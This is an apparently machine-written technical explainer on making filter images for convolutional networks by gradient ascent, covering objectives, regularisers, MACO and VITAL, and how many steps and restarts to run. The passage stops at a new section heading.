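# Making filter images by gradient ascent: how many steps, how many restarts, and how to check and report the results

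## What a filter image is and how one is made

A filter image is a synthetic picture that shows what one filter in an image-recognising neural network responds to. A filter is a learned pattern detector, and a network may contain a few hundred or many thousands of them. To make the picture, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that raises the filter's output. Researchers call this procedure activation maximisation, or sometimes feature visualisation.

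The method has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images, recorded from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) begin their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with that experiment. One could repeat it on a network by feeding in a large collection of photographs and keeping those that give the highest output. But the collection may lack the image that would show what the filter responds to, and when a photograph of a bird on a branch gives a high output, it is often unclear which of the two is responsible, whereas a synthetic image starts with neither a bird nor a branch.

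### From pixels to activations

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, each with its own filters. A filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The layer places the block over one spot of its input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. Most networks then adjust the sum a little and replace it with zero if it is negative. The result is the filter's activation at that spot. The layer repeats this with the same weights at every other spot, so a filter with a high activation on a vertical edge in the top left corner will also have one on the same edge at the bottom right.

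One filter therefore turns the whole image into a map of activations. A layer with 45 filters produces 45 maps, which together form the input to the next layer. Filters in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Manning's *Interpreting what convnets learn*, the publisher's overview of a textbook chapter, describes early layers as edge and colour detectors, and deeper ones as encoding parts such as a cat's ear or eye.

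The face detector in dlib, an open-source software library, is small enough to list in full. The filter counts and window sizes come from *dnn_mmod_face_detection_ex.cpp*, the dlib sample program that loads the detector. The last two columns are calculated from these.

| Layer | Filters | Window | Weights per filter | Width of image patch covered (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 × 5 | 75 | 5 |
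| 2 | 32 | 5 × 5 | 400 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 5 × 5 | 800 | 29 |
| 4 | 45 | 5 × 5 | 800 | 61 |
| 5 | 45 | 5 × 5 | 1,125 | 93 |
| 6 | 45 | 5 × 5 | 1,125 | 125 |
| 7 | 1 | 9 × 9 | 3,645 | 189 |

The patches grow so fast because the first three layers apply their filters only at every second position. From the third layer on, neighbouring positions in a map lie eight pixels apart in the image. The single filter in layer 7 gives the face score. A high activation at a position means the network has detected a face centred there.

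First-layer filters can be viewed without a search, because a program can display their stored weights directly. Each filter has 5 × 5 positions with three weights each, one for each colour, so it can be shown as a tiny colour picture. Machine Learning Mastery's *How to Visualize Filters and Feature Maps in Convolutional Neural Networks* calls plotting the learned filters directly perhaps the simplest visualisation.

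A filter in layer 6 has 1,125 weights, arranged in 45 sheets of 5 × 5. Each sheet corresponds to a filter in layer 5 rather than to a colour. A large weight in the middle of sheet 17 means only that a strong output from filter 17 of layer 5, at that spot, raises this filter's activation. What that means in pixels depends on what filter 17 responds to, which depends in turn on 45 filters in layer 4, and so on down. Multiplying the layers together would not give a single template of 125 × 125 pixels, because the network replaces negative sums with zero. Which sums are negative depends on the image, so the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others in the patch. The practical approach is therefore to look for an image that produces a high activation.

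### The algorithm

Let x be the image, as one long list of numbers, and a(x) the activation to be raised. The problem is to find the x that makes a(x) as large as possible while the weights stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues credit Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others with introducing this problem under its present name. The usual method is gradient ascent.

1. Fill the starting image x(0) with random numbers.
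2. Pass the current image x(t) through the network and compute a(x(t)).
3. Compute the gradient of a with respect to the image. This is a list as long as the image itself, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that one number in the image rose slightly.
4. Update the image: x(t+1) = x(t) + step size × gradient.
5. Go back to 2, and stop after a set number of steps.
6. For a second picture of the same filter, start again at 1 with new random numbers.

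One pass through points 2 to 4 is a step. A complete optimisation, from random start to finished picture, is a run, and every further run on the same filter is a restart. The gradient takes little work to compute because the software that trains networks already includes backpropagation, which works backwards from the output layer by layer. Training uses backpropagation to change the weights, whereas making a filter image uses it to change the image while the weights stay fixed. The step size is chosen by trial and error. Nguyen and colleagues note that one may also stop when the activation reaches a chosen threshold instead of counting steps.

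Point 2 involves an unstated choice of objective, the single number that gradient ascent increases. A filter outputs a map of many activations. Most people use the average over the map as the objective, while others use the activation at a single position.

fchollet (2020), in *Visualizing what convnets learn*, gives working code of about this length for the Keras library. The program starts from an image of 180 × 180 pixels that is nearly uniform grey, with faint random noise. The objective is the filter's mean activation, leaving out a border two positions wide. Before each update the program scales the gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by 10, so that the image moves the same distance at every step however steep or flat the slope. Ten sounds like a lot, but it is spread over 97,200 numbers, which comes to a typical change of 0.03 for each on a scale from −1 to 1. (A comment in the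 code gives 20 steps. The loop runs 30.) Finally the program resets the contrast to a standard level and crops the edges, so the brightness of the picture on the page carries no information about how strongly the filter responded.

The resulting image often does not look like anything recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues ran the bare algorithm on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier, and obtained an image that strongly activates the output and is classified as a bell pepper, but looks like high-frequency noise to a person. Fleuret explains in his course notes, *Optimizing inputs*, that training teaches such a network to tell classes apart, so an image that maximises its response need not be realistic. People therefore nearly always add a constraint to the bare algorithm, such as a penalty on extreme pixels or a random shift of the image before each step, to keep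 the image from turning into noise.

### Two steps by hand

A case small enough for pencil and paper shows what the update does. Take an image of two pixels, left and right, where 0 stands for mid-grey, positive numbers for lighter and negative numbers for darker. Let the filter have the weights w = (0.6, −0.8), with no replacement of negative sums, so that its activation is

a(x) = 0.6 × left − 0.8 × right.

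This is a tiny edge detector whose activation is high when the left pixel is light and the right one is dark. Raising the left pixel's value by a small amount raises the activation by 0.6 times that amount, and raising the right pixel's value lowers it by 0.8 times that amount. The gradient is therefore (0.6, −0.8), the same as the weights, for every image.

Without a constraint, each step would add another positive multiple of w to the image, and the activation would grow without limit simply because the contrast does. To prevent this, we divide both pixels by the image's length after every step, which brings the length back to 1. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

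The ascent starts from x(0) = (0.8, 0.6), two light pixels, where the activation is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With a step size of 1, the first update gives (0.8 + 0.6, 0.6 − 0.8) = (1.4, −0.2). Dividing this by its length, 1.414, gives x(1) = (0.99, −0.14). The second update gives (1.59, −0.94), which has length 1.848, so x(2) = (0.86, −0.51).

| Step | Image (left, right) | Activation | Angle between image and weights |
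|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.00 | 90° |
| 1 | (0.99, −0.14) | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | (0.86, −0.51) | 0.92 | 22.5° |
| limit | (0.60, −0.80) | 1.00 | 0° |

If we draw the image and the weights as two arrows from the same point, each step turns the image towards the weights. With these numbers, the angle between them halves at each step, because the sum of two arrows of equal length points midway between them. After ten steps the angle is below a tenth of a degree. The image approaches a copy of the filter's weights, which is the length-1 image with the highest activation, because the activation here is the cosine of the angle.

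For a filter of this kind, nearly every start leads to the same picture. The one exception is the exact opposite of the weights, where the first update cancels to zero. Restarts waste computing time, and so does the search itself, because the weights can be viewed directly. In a deep filter, the gradient changes as the image changes, so two runs from different noise can finish at different local maxima. A local maximum is an image that no small change improves, though a quite different image may score higher.

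### Faces from a face detector

Jacob Gildenblat, a computer-vision developer, made filter images from the dlib detector and met most of the difficulties that others will meet. He published the project as dlib_facedetector_pytorch, according to *Repository Issues*, a page on a third-party site that lists his code. His work dates from about the spring of 2018, and another page on the site, *jacobgil repositories*, lists the code as last changed on 31 March 2018.

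Davis King, who wrote dlib, had presented the detector about a year and a half earlier in *Easily Create High Quality Object Detectors with Deep Learning* (2016). He trained it on 6,975 faces in a wide range of poses, selected from several public collections. On FDDB, a standard face detection test that consists mostly of frontal views, it found 88% of the labelled faces and raised 90 false alarms. King checked the false alarms and found that all but one were real faces that the test set's labellers had missed. The network therefore almost certainly contains good information about faces, including faces seen from many sides.

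King trained the network with max-margin object detection, which matters for the images because it penalises the network for a high score when a face lies off the centre of the window. The network therefore learns to give one sharp response for each face instead of a cluster of overlapping ones.

Gildenblat first copied the detector's weights into PyTorch, a neural network framework, and checked that the copy could find faces in webcam video. He then moved on to activation maximisation, and he says he tried many things before it worked.

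He maximized the activation at the centre position of the filter's map. *Visualizing CNN filters with Keras* (A Computer Vision and Machine learning blog, 2016) describes his earlier exercise with a general image classifier, in which he had maximized the average over the map. With the face detector, he wrote, it was the centre position that gave him faces, which he thought was probably due to the training, since the score is highest for a face in the middle of the window. That explanation fits the face score in layer 7 best, because the penalty for off-centre faces applies directly to that score and affects the filters in lower layers only through it.

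Without a constraint, his images were extremely noisy. The constraint that worked best was rotation. Before computing each gradient, he rotated the image by a random angle of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and afterwards he rotated it back. Noise that excites the filter at one angle usually doesn't at the next, so it doesn't build up over the steps, whereas a nose or an eye still excites the filter when rotated. He thought random horizontal flips also helped.

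He dropped two other constraints, neither of which helped much with the faces. One was a bilateral filter on the gradient, which smooths flat regions while preserving edges. The other was decay, which multiplies every pixel by 0.95 at each step to keep values from growing extreme. But on the image classifier in 2016, a stronger decay factor of 0.8 had made some filters converge that, according to the earlier post, "did not converge at all" without it. The two exercises differ in network, objective and decay factor, so comparing them can't show whether decay itself helps. They do suggest that a constraint's success on one network is weak evidence that it will work on the next.

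For each filter, he made 10 runs of 900 steps, which produced 10 images and took 9,000 updates in total. Doing the same for all 45 filters of layer 6 would take 405,000 updates.

The results depended on the layer. For the last convolutional layer, the images tended to contain several faces at once, often in different poses. If Gildenblat counted layers as dlib's code does, this layer consists of the single filter that gives the face score. He found the result natural because that filter combines the outputs of the previous layer, and many kinds of face can activate it. The filter may also simply have room for several faces, since it covers a patch 189 pixels wide, one and a half times as wide as the patch covered by a filter in the previous layer.

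For layer 6, the layer before it, the images showed single faces. Gildenblat guessed that these filters had become much more selective about the kind of face they respond to. He also noticed that different runs on one filter often returned different poses and expressions "of the same face". If he is right, a filter in layer 6 represents something like a type of face, whichever way the head is turned, and a single run would have shown only one view of it.

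He also searched for images that push the activation as low as possible. These often showed faces again, or parts of faces, away from the centre of the image. This agrees well with the training, which counts an off-centre face as a mistake, so the network learns to score it low. This is perhaps the best-supported of his explanations, because the penalty predicts where faces should appear both when the score is high and when it is low.

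These observations come from one practitioner looking at his own images. He published no activation values for the finished images and no measure of how similar two runs were. He judged by eye that two synthetic heads with different expressions, one facing left and one facing right, were the same face. A sceptic could argue that a detector trained on thousands of faces has learned general features of faces, so any two of its images will look related. Answering this objection would require showing that runs on one filter resemble each other more than they resemble runs on neighbouring filters, and he did not report that comparison.

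Some filters gave images that did not correspond to faces, and others gave several faces instead of one. Gildenblat mentioned these cases but did not count them, and he showed only a selection of the filters, so it is unclear whether most of the 45 gave a clear single face or only a handful did.

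## Choosing what to maximise and how to constrain the image

A number of steps or restarts is only meaningful for a given objective and set of constraints. Gildenblat's 10 runs of 900 steps used one objective, the activation at the centre position, and one main constraint, random rotations. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made images for the class scores of FlexiViT, a large image classifier. With random crops and added noise during the run, the score reached about 5. Without them it reached 11.7, but the images were further from real photographs on both of the measures used. A rule such as "stop when the score reaches 8" would end the runs without crops and noise but might never end the runs with them.

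### Which number to maximise

The five objectives in this table come from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). Softmax is the final operation that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

| Objective | Quantity | Typical effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One position | The filter's activation at one spot | The pattern appears within the patch that the spot covers |
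| Whole map | The filter's activations at all positions, usually averaged | Copies of the pattern fill the image |
| Whole layer | The squares of all activations in a layer | Patterns from many filters mix |
| Class score | The output for one class before softmax | Parts of the object, often in several copies |
| Class probability | The output after softmax | Emphasis on what separates the class from others |

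When you maximise the activation at a single position, pixels outside its receptive field have zero gradient, so they stay as they started unless a constraint changes them. When you maximise the mean over the whole map, every further copy of the pattern raises the objective. On a map of 13 × 13 positions, one activation of 50 gives a mean of 0.3 and twenty give 5.9, if the others are zero. Five wheels in an image made this way are therefore not evidence that the filter responds to groups of wheels. Olah and colleagues used the whole-map objective for most of their images. It doesn't explain Gildenblat's several faces, because he maximised a single position.

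Maximising a class score also produces repetition, even though the score is a single number. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that contain scattered pieces of pepper but no whole pepper. Their explanation is that pixel-by-pixel changes raise the activation most easily by adding another local fragment, such as a patch of shiny green skin, whereas a coherent object requires coordinated changes across the image.

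The choice between score and probability is disputed. Suppose the score for "hartebeest" is 10 and the score for "impala", a similar antelope, is 9, with no other classes. The probability of "hartebeest" is then 73%. To reach 90%, the gap between the scores has to grow from 1 to 2.2, and lowering "impala" to 7.8 does this just as well as raising "hartebeest" to 11.2. The gradient contains both routes:

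gradient of log p(i) = gradient of a(i) − sum over all classes j of p(j) × gradient of a(j).

Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising the class scores than by maximising the probabilities. The usual explanation is that the second term lets the program suppress rival classes instead of drawing the target. They mention another possible explanation, that softmax is harder to optimise through. This has some support, because the gradient of the probability is p(i) times the expression above, and with 1,000 classes p(i) starts at around a thousandth, which makes the gradient small at first.

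Nguyen and colleagues prefer softmax or its logarithm, because an image that maximises the "hartebeest" score may activate "impala" even more strongly and so not show what is particular to the target. They extend the idea to hidden layers by applying softmax across the filters of one layer. Softmax suits someone who wants to know what distinguishes a filter from its neighbours, while the plain activation is suitable for finding what activates it.

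### Why unconstrained ascent ends in noise

The noise in unconstrained images is high-frequency, meaning that brightness or colour flips from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues found that a long run also brings out some of what the filter detects, but the noise dominates, and carefully tuning the step size doesn't remove it.

Strided convolutions, such as the first three layers of the dlib face detector, are part of the cause because they skip positions. The detector's first layer uses windows five pixels wide, placed two pixels apart, so the pixels along a row are covered alternately by three windows and by two. In two dimensions, the number of windows covering each pixel is 9, 6, 6 or 4, in a repeating block of 2 × 2 pixels. Backpropagation adds up one contribution for each window, so if all the weights were equal, some pixels would receive more than twice the gradient of their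 diagonal neighbours. The next two layers add coarser grids that repeat every 4 and 8 pixels, and every gradient step adds these grids to the image.

Many classifiers use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block. During backpropagation, the gradient goes to that one position and the others get zero. Olah and colleagues show checkerboards of this kind in the gradient, but they consider them only part of the cause and say they don't fully understand the rest.

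Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer a second explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on real photographs, while the five for the finest patterns had 5.4. For both kinds to count equally in a second-layer filter, the fine ones would need larger weights. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so it would amplify fine detail on the way to the pixels. They measured the activations but only inferred the larger weights, and they call the explanation tentative.

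### Penalties, blurring and clipping

A program can subtract a penalty R(x) from the objective and maximise a(x) − R(x). It can also change the image directly after each step:

x(t+1) = r(x(t) + step size × gradient),

where r is an operation such as a slight blur. The second form allows operations that don't correspond to any penalty.

The simplest constraint is on the norm, the overall size of the pixel values measured from mid-grey or from the average photograph. It can be applied as a penalty, R(x) = λ × (sum of squared pixel values), where λ sets the strength, or as a decay operation, r(x) = (1 − θ)x, with θ = 0.05 in Gildenblat's work on the face detector. At that rate, less than 1% of what was in the image remains after 100 steps unless the gradient keeps renewing it. Yosinski and colleagues found that optimisation fails when decay is too strong. The constraint may also make the image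 greyer for reasons unrelated to the filter, and it may suppress a small bright highlight that the filter does respond to.

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In one common form,

R(x) = λ × sum over pixels of (|difference from right neighbour| + |difference from neighbour below|).

A row of eight pixels with one edge, 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1, has a total variation of 1, while the stripes 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 have a total variation of 7. Penalising total variation helps suppress noise, but it also penalises the fine stripes that some filters respond to. The image therefore tends towards flat areas of colour even when the filter responds to texture.

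Blurring also reduces fine detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies a wave pattern of frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by exp(−2π²σ²f²). With σ = 1, stripes that repeat every 2 pixels lose 99% of their contrast and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels lose 7%. Edges consist partly of high frequencies, so blurring softens them too, and it can turn fur into a smooth patch. A bilateral filter like Gildenblat's does slightly less damage.

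Yosinski and colleagues added two kinds of clipping. One sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The other removes the pixels that contribute least to the activation, estimating each pixel's contribution by multiplying its values by their gradients, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value. Both leave the main object on an empty background. Because the clipping creates this background, it is not evidence that the filter ignores an object's surroundings.

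They worked with a network nearly identical to AlexNet, an early image classifier, and had to choose settings for all four operations together. They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting images and kept four combinations that complemented one another.

| Decay θ | Blur width | Blur every | Smallest values clipped | Smallest contributions clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
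| 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | – | 20% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 steps | 0 | 90% |

They judged the third row the best single choice. It tends to give coarse, smooth patterns, while the second row gives fine ones. They reported that a set of images made with these settings nearly always let them guess the class. But they had picked the settings to produce recognisable images, so this is weak evidence that the images are faithful. Using all four settings on one filter, as they did, is useful because a feature that appears under very different constraints is less likely to come from any one of them.

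### Random transformations and Fourier coordinates

Random shifts and scalings work in the same way as Gildenblat's rotations. The program draws a new random transformation τ at every step, so in effect it maximises the average of a(τ(x)) over these transformations. Small shifts, called jitter, directly counteract the checkerboard because moving the image by one pixel swaps the pixels under many windows with those under few. Over many steps, the differences largely average out.

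The drawback is that the picture has to activate the filter under every transformation in the set. If a filter responds only to lines at one angle, rotations of up to 30 degrees, as in Gildenblat's runs, favour a compromise, perhaps a fan of lines or a rounder shape. Random scaling can likewise favour textures that look similar at several sizes. A picture made with strong rotations therefore isn't evidence that the filter tolerates rotation.

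Another technique changes the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate between pixels. The Fourier transform F computes the strength and position of each wave. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues therefore write the image as

x = F⁻¹(w × z),

where z is the list of numbers that the program adjusts and w is a fixed factor for each wave, large for broad waves and small for fine ones. They choose w so that all the numbers in z would vary about equally across photographs. If w is proportional to 1/f, a plain gradient step changes each wave in proportion to w². A wave that repeats every 64 pixels then moves 1,024 times as fast, for the same gradient, as one that repeats every 2 pixels. They also separate the colours, using the correlations between red,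 green and blue that they measured in the training photographs.

In principle, changing the coordinates excludes no image and leaves the local maxima the same, but the ascent takes a different route and ends at a different maximum. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new coordinates merely speed up the ascent or also act as a constraint. Ordinary ascent kept improving over exponentially more steps, which suggests that the coordinates only speed it up. But they also reduced fine patterns even with every other constraint switched off. In a run of ordinary length, they favour broad shapes and the colour combinations of the training set, so a soft coloured background may come from the coordinates.

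Their full recipe combines the two techniques. The network is GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They optimise in the decorrelated Fourier coordinates with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number separately, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program does the following, in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
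2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

These transformations are all small. The rotations are a sixth as large as Gildenblat's, so a filter that responds strongly at only one angle loses little of its response. The recipe became the standard baseline for later methods.

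### Searching within a generative model

The strongest constraint restricts the search to images that a second network can draw. A generator G turns a short list of numbers h, called a code, into an image. The program adjusts the code instead of the pixels and maximises

a(G(h)) − R(h),

with a mild penalty R to keep the code within a normal range. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own version, in which the code has 4,096 numbers. They trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of the classifier CaffeNet, and also to make its output hard to tell from real photographs. A small change in the code moves many pixels together, which is why whole objects appear instead of scattered fragments.

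The generator makes these images look the most natural, but also makes them the hardest to interpret. If a candle stands on a table, the table may be there because the filter responds to it or because the generator usually draws tables under candles. A generator trained only on faces returns a face for every filter, even one that responds to curved edges. Nguyen and colleagues also found little variety in the results, which resembled the nine photographs with the highest activation. Runs therefore agree partly because of the generator.

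### Methods for deeper networks

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer classifiers. Fel and colleagues used its coordinates to make ten images for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. On average, the images had far more fine detail than photographs do, which wasn't the case with the older networks LeNet and VGG. In their experience, adding transformations doesn't fix this, however many are used.

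Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, fixes how strong each wave is and lets the program choose only where its crests lie. Each wave has a magnitude r and a phase φ. The program sets r to the average over real photographs and searches for the φ that maximises the average activation of

x = F⁻¹(r × exp(iφ))

under random crops and noise. The crops cover about a quarter of the image on average. Fine noise can't build up, because the total amount of fine detail is fixed. The method relies on evidence that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

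On three networks, MACO's images were closer to photographs of the right class than the 2017 method's. Six other classifiers recognised between 48% and 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. Fel and colleagues also showed 174 people images for a class output. They then showed them two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate the output more. People who had seen MACO images did better than people who had seen the 2017 method's images. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

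MACO may add the texture of an average photograph to the image. A filter that responds to a plain surface can't get a plain image, because MACO keeps the strength of every wave fixed. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network has learned may require images outside the natural range. They provide a transparency map, which hides the areas where the gradient was small during the run, but the map didn't significantly improve people's answers.

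*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the distribution of activations from reference images instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the 50 reference images are photographs of that class, and for a hidden filter they are the patches of photographs that activate it most. The program records the activations that these images cause in several layers, then adjusts a new image until its activations have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and takes the mean squared difference between entries of equal rank.

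Sorting the activations discards their positions, so a wheel may appear anywhere in the image, but the number of wheels still affects the error. If a filter's map in the references typically has one activation of 9 and eight zeros, an image with five activations of 9 and four zeros has a mean squared error of 4 × 81 / 9 = 36. Keeping this error low removes the repeated patterns. For hidden filters, the program also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, so grass that merely appears alongside a bird's beak in the photographs counts for less.

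The table shows results for class images on ResNet50, a widely used classifier. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. FID measures the distance between a set of generated images and real ones, and lower is better. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's activations and works only for classes.

| Method | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
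|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

MACO's poor result is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that other classifiers recognised at least 82% of its images for a similar network. The image sizes and software differed, and each team compared its own method with a rival method that it ran itself. Such rankings deserve caution until an independent team repeats the tests. The FID score also favours VITAL because it compares the kind of statistics that VITAL matches.

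For hidden filters the margin is smaller. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 of them and compared each filter image with the 50 photographs that activate the filter most. A VITAL image gave the higher activation in about 56% of these comparisons, a MACO image in 26% and a 2017-style image in 31%. Gradient ascent under the MACO and 2017-style constraints therefore usually produced images that activated the filter less than these photographs did, even though it was maximising activation.

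Much of the content of VITAL's images comes from its reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference images, the share of generated images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 still recognised 99.9% of them, so testing filter images only on the network they were made from can miss a change that another model detects. When the reference images were chosen at random from all classes, the generated images were no longer coherent.

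Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, leave the image unconstrained and change the direction of the step. For a given image, a network acts like a linear filter whose weights W(x) depend on which of its parts are switched on. Their "pullback" carries the target back through those weights. In a network built from convolutions, max-pooling and the replacement of negative sums by zero, this equals the gradient, so they also soften the switches on the way back. A filter slightly below zero then passes on part of the signal instead of none, and max-pooling spreads it over several positions instead of one. The network's forward computation stays the same. The update is

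x(t+1) = x(t) + 20 × (softened pullback, scaled to length 1),

usually for only five steps.

They tested it on 1,000 photographs and three networks. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons across several explanation methods and worsened them in seven. For the ascent method, it reduced infidelity (the error in predicting how the class score changes when parts of the photograph change) by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5. Their pictures show clear ostrich necks and beaks emerging in photographs without ostriches, where ordinary gradient ascent gives mostly noise.

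But each run starts from a photograph, which supplies most of the structure in the result. Satkiewicz and colleagues target class scores and leave hidden filters to future work. They measure how well a change to a photograph explains the network's output, and don't test pictures grown from random noise. A softened direction also may not raise the activation fastest, or raise it at all.

For a filter in a small convolutional network such as dlib's, the 2017 recipe is still a reasonable start, since the excess fine detail appeared in newer and deeper networks. For those networks, MACO needs only the average wave strengths of the photographs. VITAL scored better on hidden filters, but testing its images against photographs requires different photographs from the ones used to make them.

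## How many steps to run

Published step counts range from 20 to 3,000. The lowest is from *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Chollet, 2016), an early tutorial for the Keras library that its author now calls very outdated. The highest is from *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which ran gradient ascent on a network that predicts brain activity, looking for the image that most excites a chosen region of the visual cortex. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) used 100 steps on features inside the image generator Stable Diffusion.

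Many people will use their software library's default number of steps. Lucent, a PyTorch library for making filter images, stops after 512 steps by default. At least two libraries offer MACO, the method that fixes the strength of every wave. Its default is 256 steps in Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* and 1,000 in serre-lab's *Horama*.

The table lists these counts with their settings. Dashes mark missing values.

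| Source | Network | Optimiser and step size | Image coordinates | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | VGG16 | Plain ascent, rescaled gradient, – | Pixels | 20 |
| fchollet | ResNet50V2 | Plain ascent, rescaled gradient, 10 | Pixels, 180 × 180 | 30 |
| Manning, code for the textbook's third edition | Xception | Plain ascent, rescaled gradient, 10 | Pixels, 200 × 200 | 30 |
| Gildenblat | dlib face detector | Gradient ascent, – | Pixels | 900 |
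| *Feature Visualization* | GoogLeNet | Adam, 0.05 | Fourier, decorrelated colours | 2,560 |
| Lucent, default | User's choice | – | Fourier, decorrelated colours | 512 |
| Xplique, MACO default | User's choice | Nadam (a variant of Adam), 1.0 | Fourier, phases only | 256 |
| serre-lab, MACO default | User's choice | –, 1.0 | Fourier, phases only | 1,000 |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Adam, 0.05 | The generator's compressed image code | 100 |
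| Bladon and Bent | TRIBE v2 with V-JEPA 2 | – | Fourier, 64 × 64, greyscale | 3,000 |

### Why the counts don't compare

The two Keras programs with 30 steps both use a step size of 10, but their images change at very different rates. fchollet scales the gradient of the whole image to length 1, so a typical colour value changes by 0.03 per step and by about 1 at most over the run. The textbook's code by default scales the gradient separately at each pixel, across its three colours, so a typical value changes by 10/√3, or 5.8, per step. That is 180 times as much, although the starting values only span 0.4 to 0.6. Both programs reset the contrast at the end, so the difference isn't noticeable in the finished pictures.

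Image size matters too. If fchollet's image were 360 pixels wide and high, it would have four times as many numbers, and the typical change per step would halve to 0.016. The same 30 steps would then change each pixel half as much.

Adam behaves differently because it largely cancels out the size of the gradient. As long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way, each number moves by about the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.05, 100 steps can therefore change a number by about 5, which is plenty for the image codes that Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised, where most values lie between −3 and 3. They also tried a rate of 0.001, but those runs had not converged after 100 to 200 steps, as expected when each number can change by only 0.1 to 0.2. Runs at rates of 0.05 to 0.1 had converged at 100 steps. Their runs also had a head start because they began from an image made by amplifying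 the feature inside the generator.

The same learning rate also has a different effect in Fourier coordinates, where each number controls a wave across the whole picture. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that changing the coordinates also changes the size of each maximum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ascent reaches that maximum. A run of 500 steps in pixels and one of 500 steps in Fourier coordinates may therefore be converging on different pictures.

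The amount of computing per step also varies. By default, Xplique passes 32 random crops of the image through the network at each step, and serre-lab's library passes 6. Xplique's run of 256 steps therefore processes 8,192 crops, while serre-lab's run of 1,000 steps processes 6,000.

### When to stop

Most of the programs in the table stop after a fixed number of steps. This gives every filter the same amount of computing and makes a large batch easy to plan. But some filters converge more slowly than others, so a number that suits one may stop another too early. The number is worth testing on a sample of filters from the network being studied. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned their settings on 30 of the layer's channels and 30 features that a second network had separated out of the channels, and judged the images by eye.

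Another rule is to stop the run when the activation reaches a target, but a high activation doesn't always mean the picture is finished. Chollet maximised VGG16's probability for "sea snake" and quickly reached 0.999 with an image that doesn't look like a sea snake. Szokalski and Modrzejewski drove one channel to 14.3, when its normal range was 3 to 5, and still got a mixture of eyes, paws and fur.

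It is also hard to know where to set the target. Bladon and Bent found that a photograph of a face gave a predicted activation of 0.080 in the brain's face area, while their optimised image gave 0.339. A target equal to the photograph's value would have stopped the run at less than a quarter of the activation it eventually reached. For other filters, a target based on photographs may be too high to reach. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, most MACO and 2017-style images activated the filter less than its best photographs did. A run with a target therefore also needs a maximum number of steps.

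A third rule is to stop when the activation hardly rises any more. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used this rule in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, though they also mention a maximum number of updates. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of their training images. Without a limit like this, rising contrast alone could keep the activation rising. fchollet's program doesn't limit the pixel values during the run, so anyone using this rule with it should reset the contrast before measuring the activation.

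A run that hits its maximum number of steps hasn't necessarily failed. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images that differ from a unit's preferred image but still activate it. Each search stops when it meets a criterion or after 500 iterations. On a standard network, 87% of the searches for low-level changes ran to the limit, compared with 6% of those for high-level changes. The distance from the preferred image had levelled off by the limit on average, though it may still have been changing in some searches.

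### A finished-looking image may not have converged

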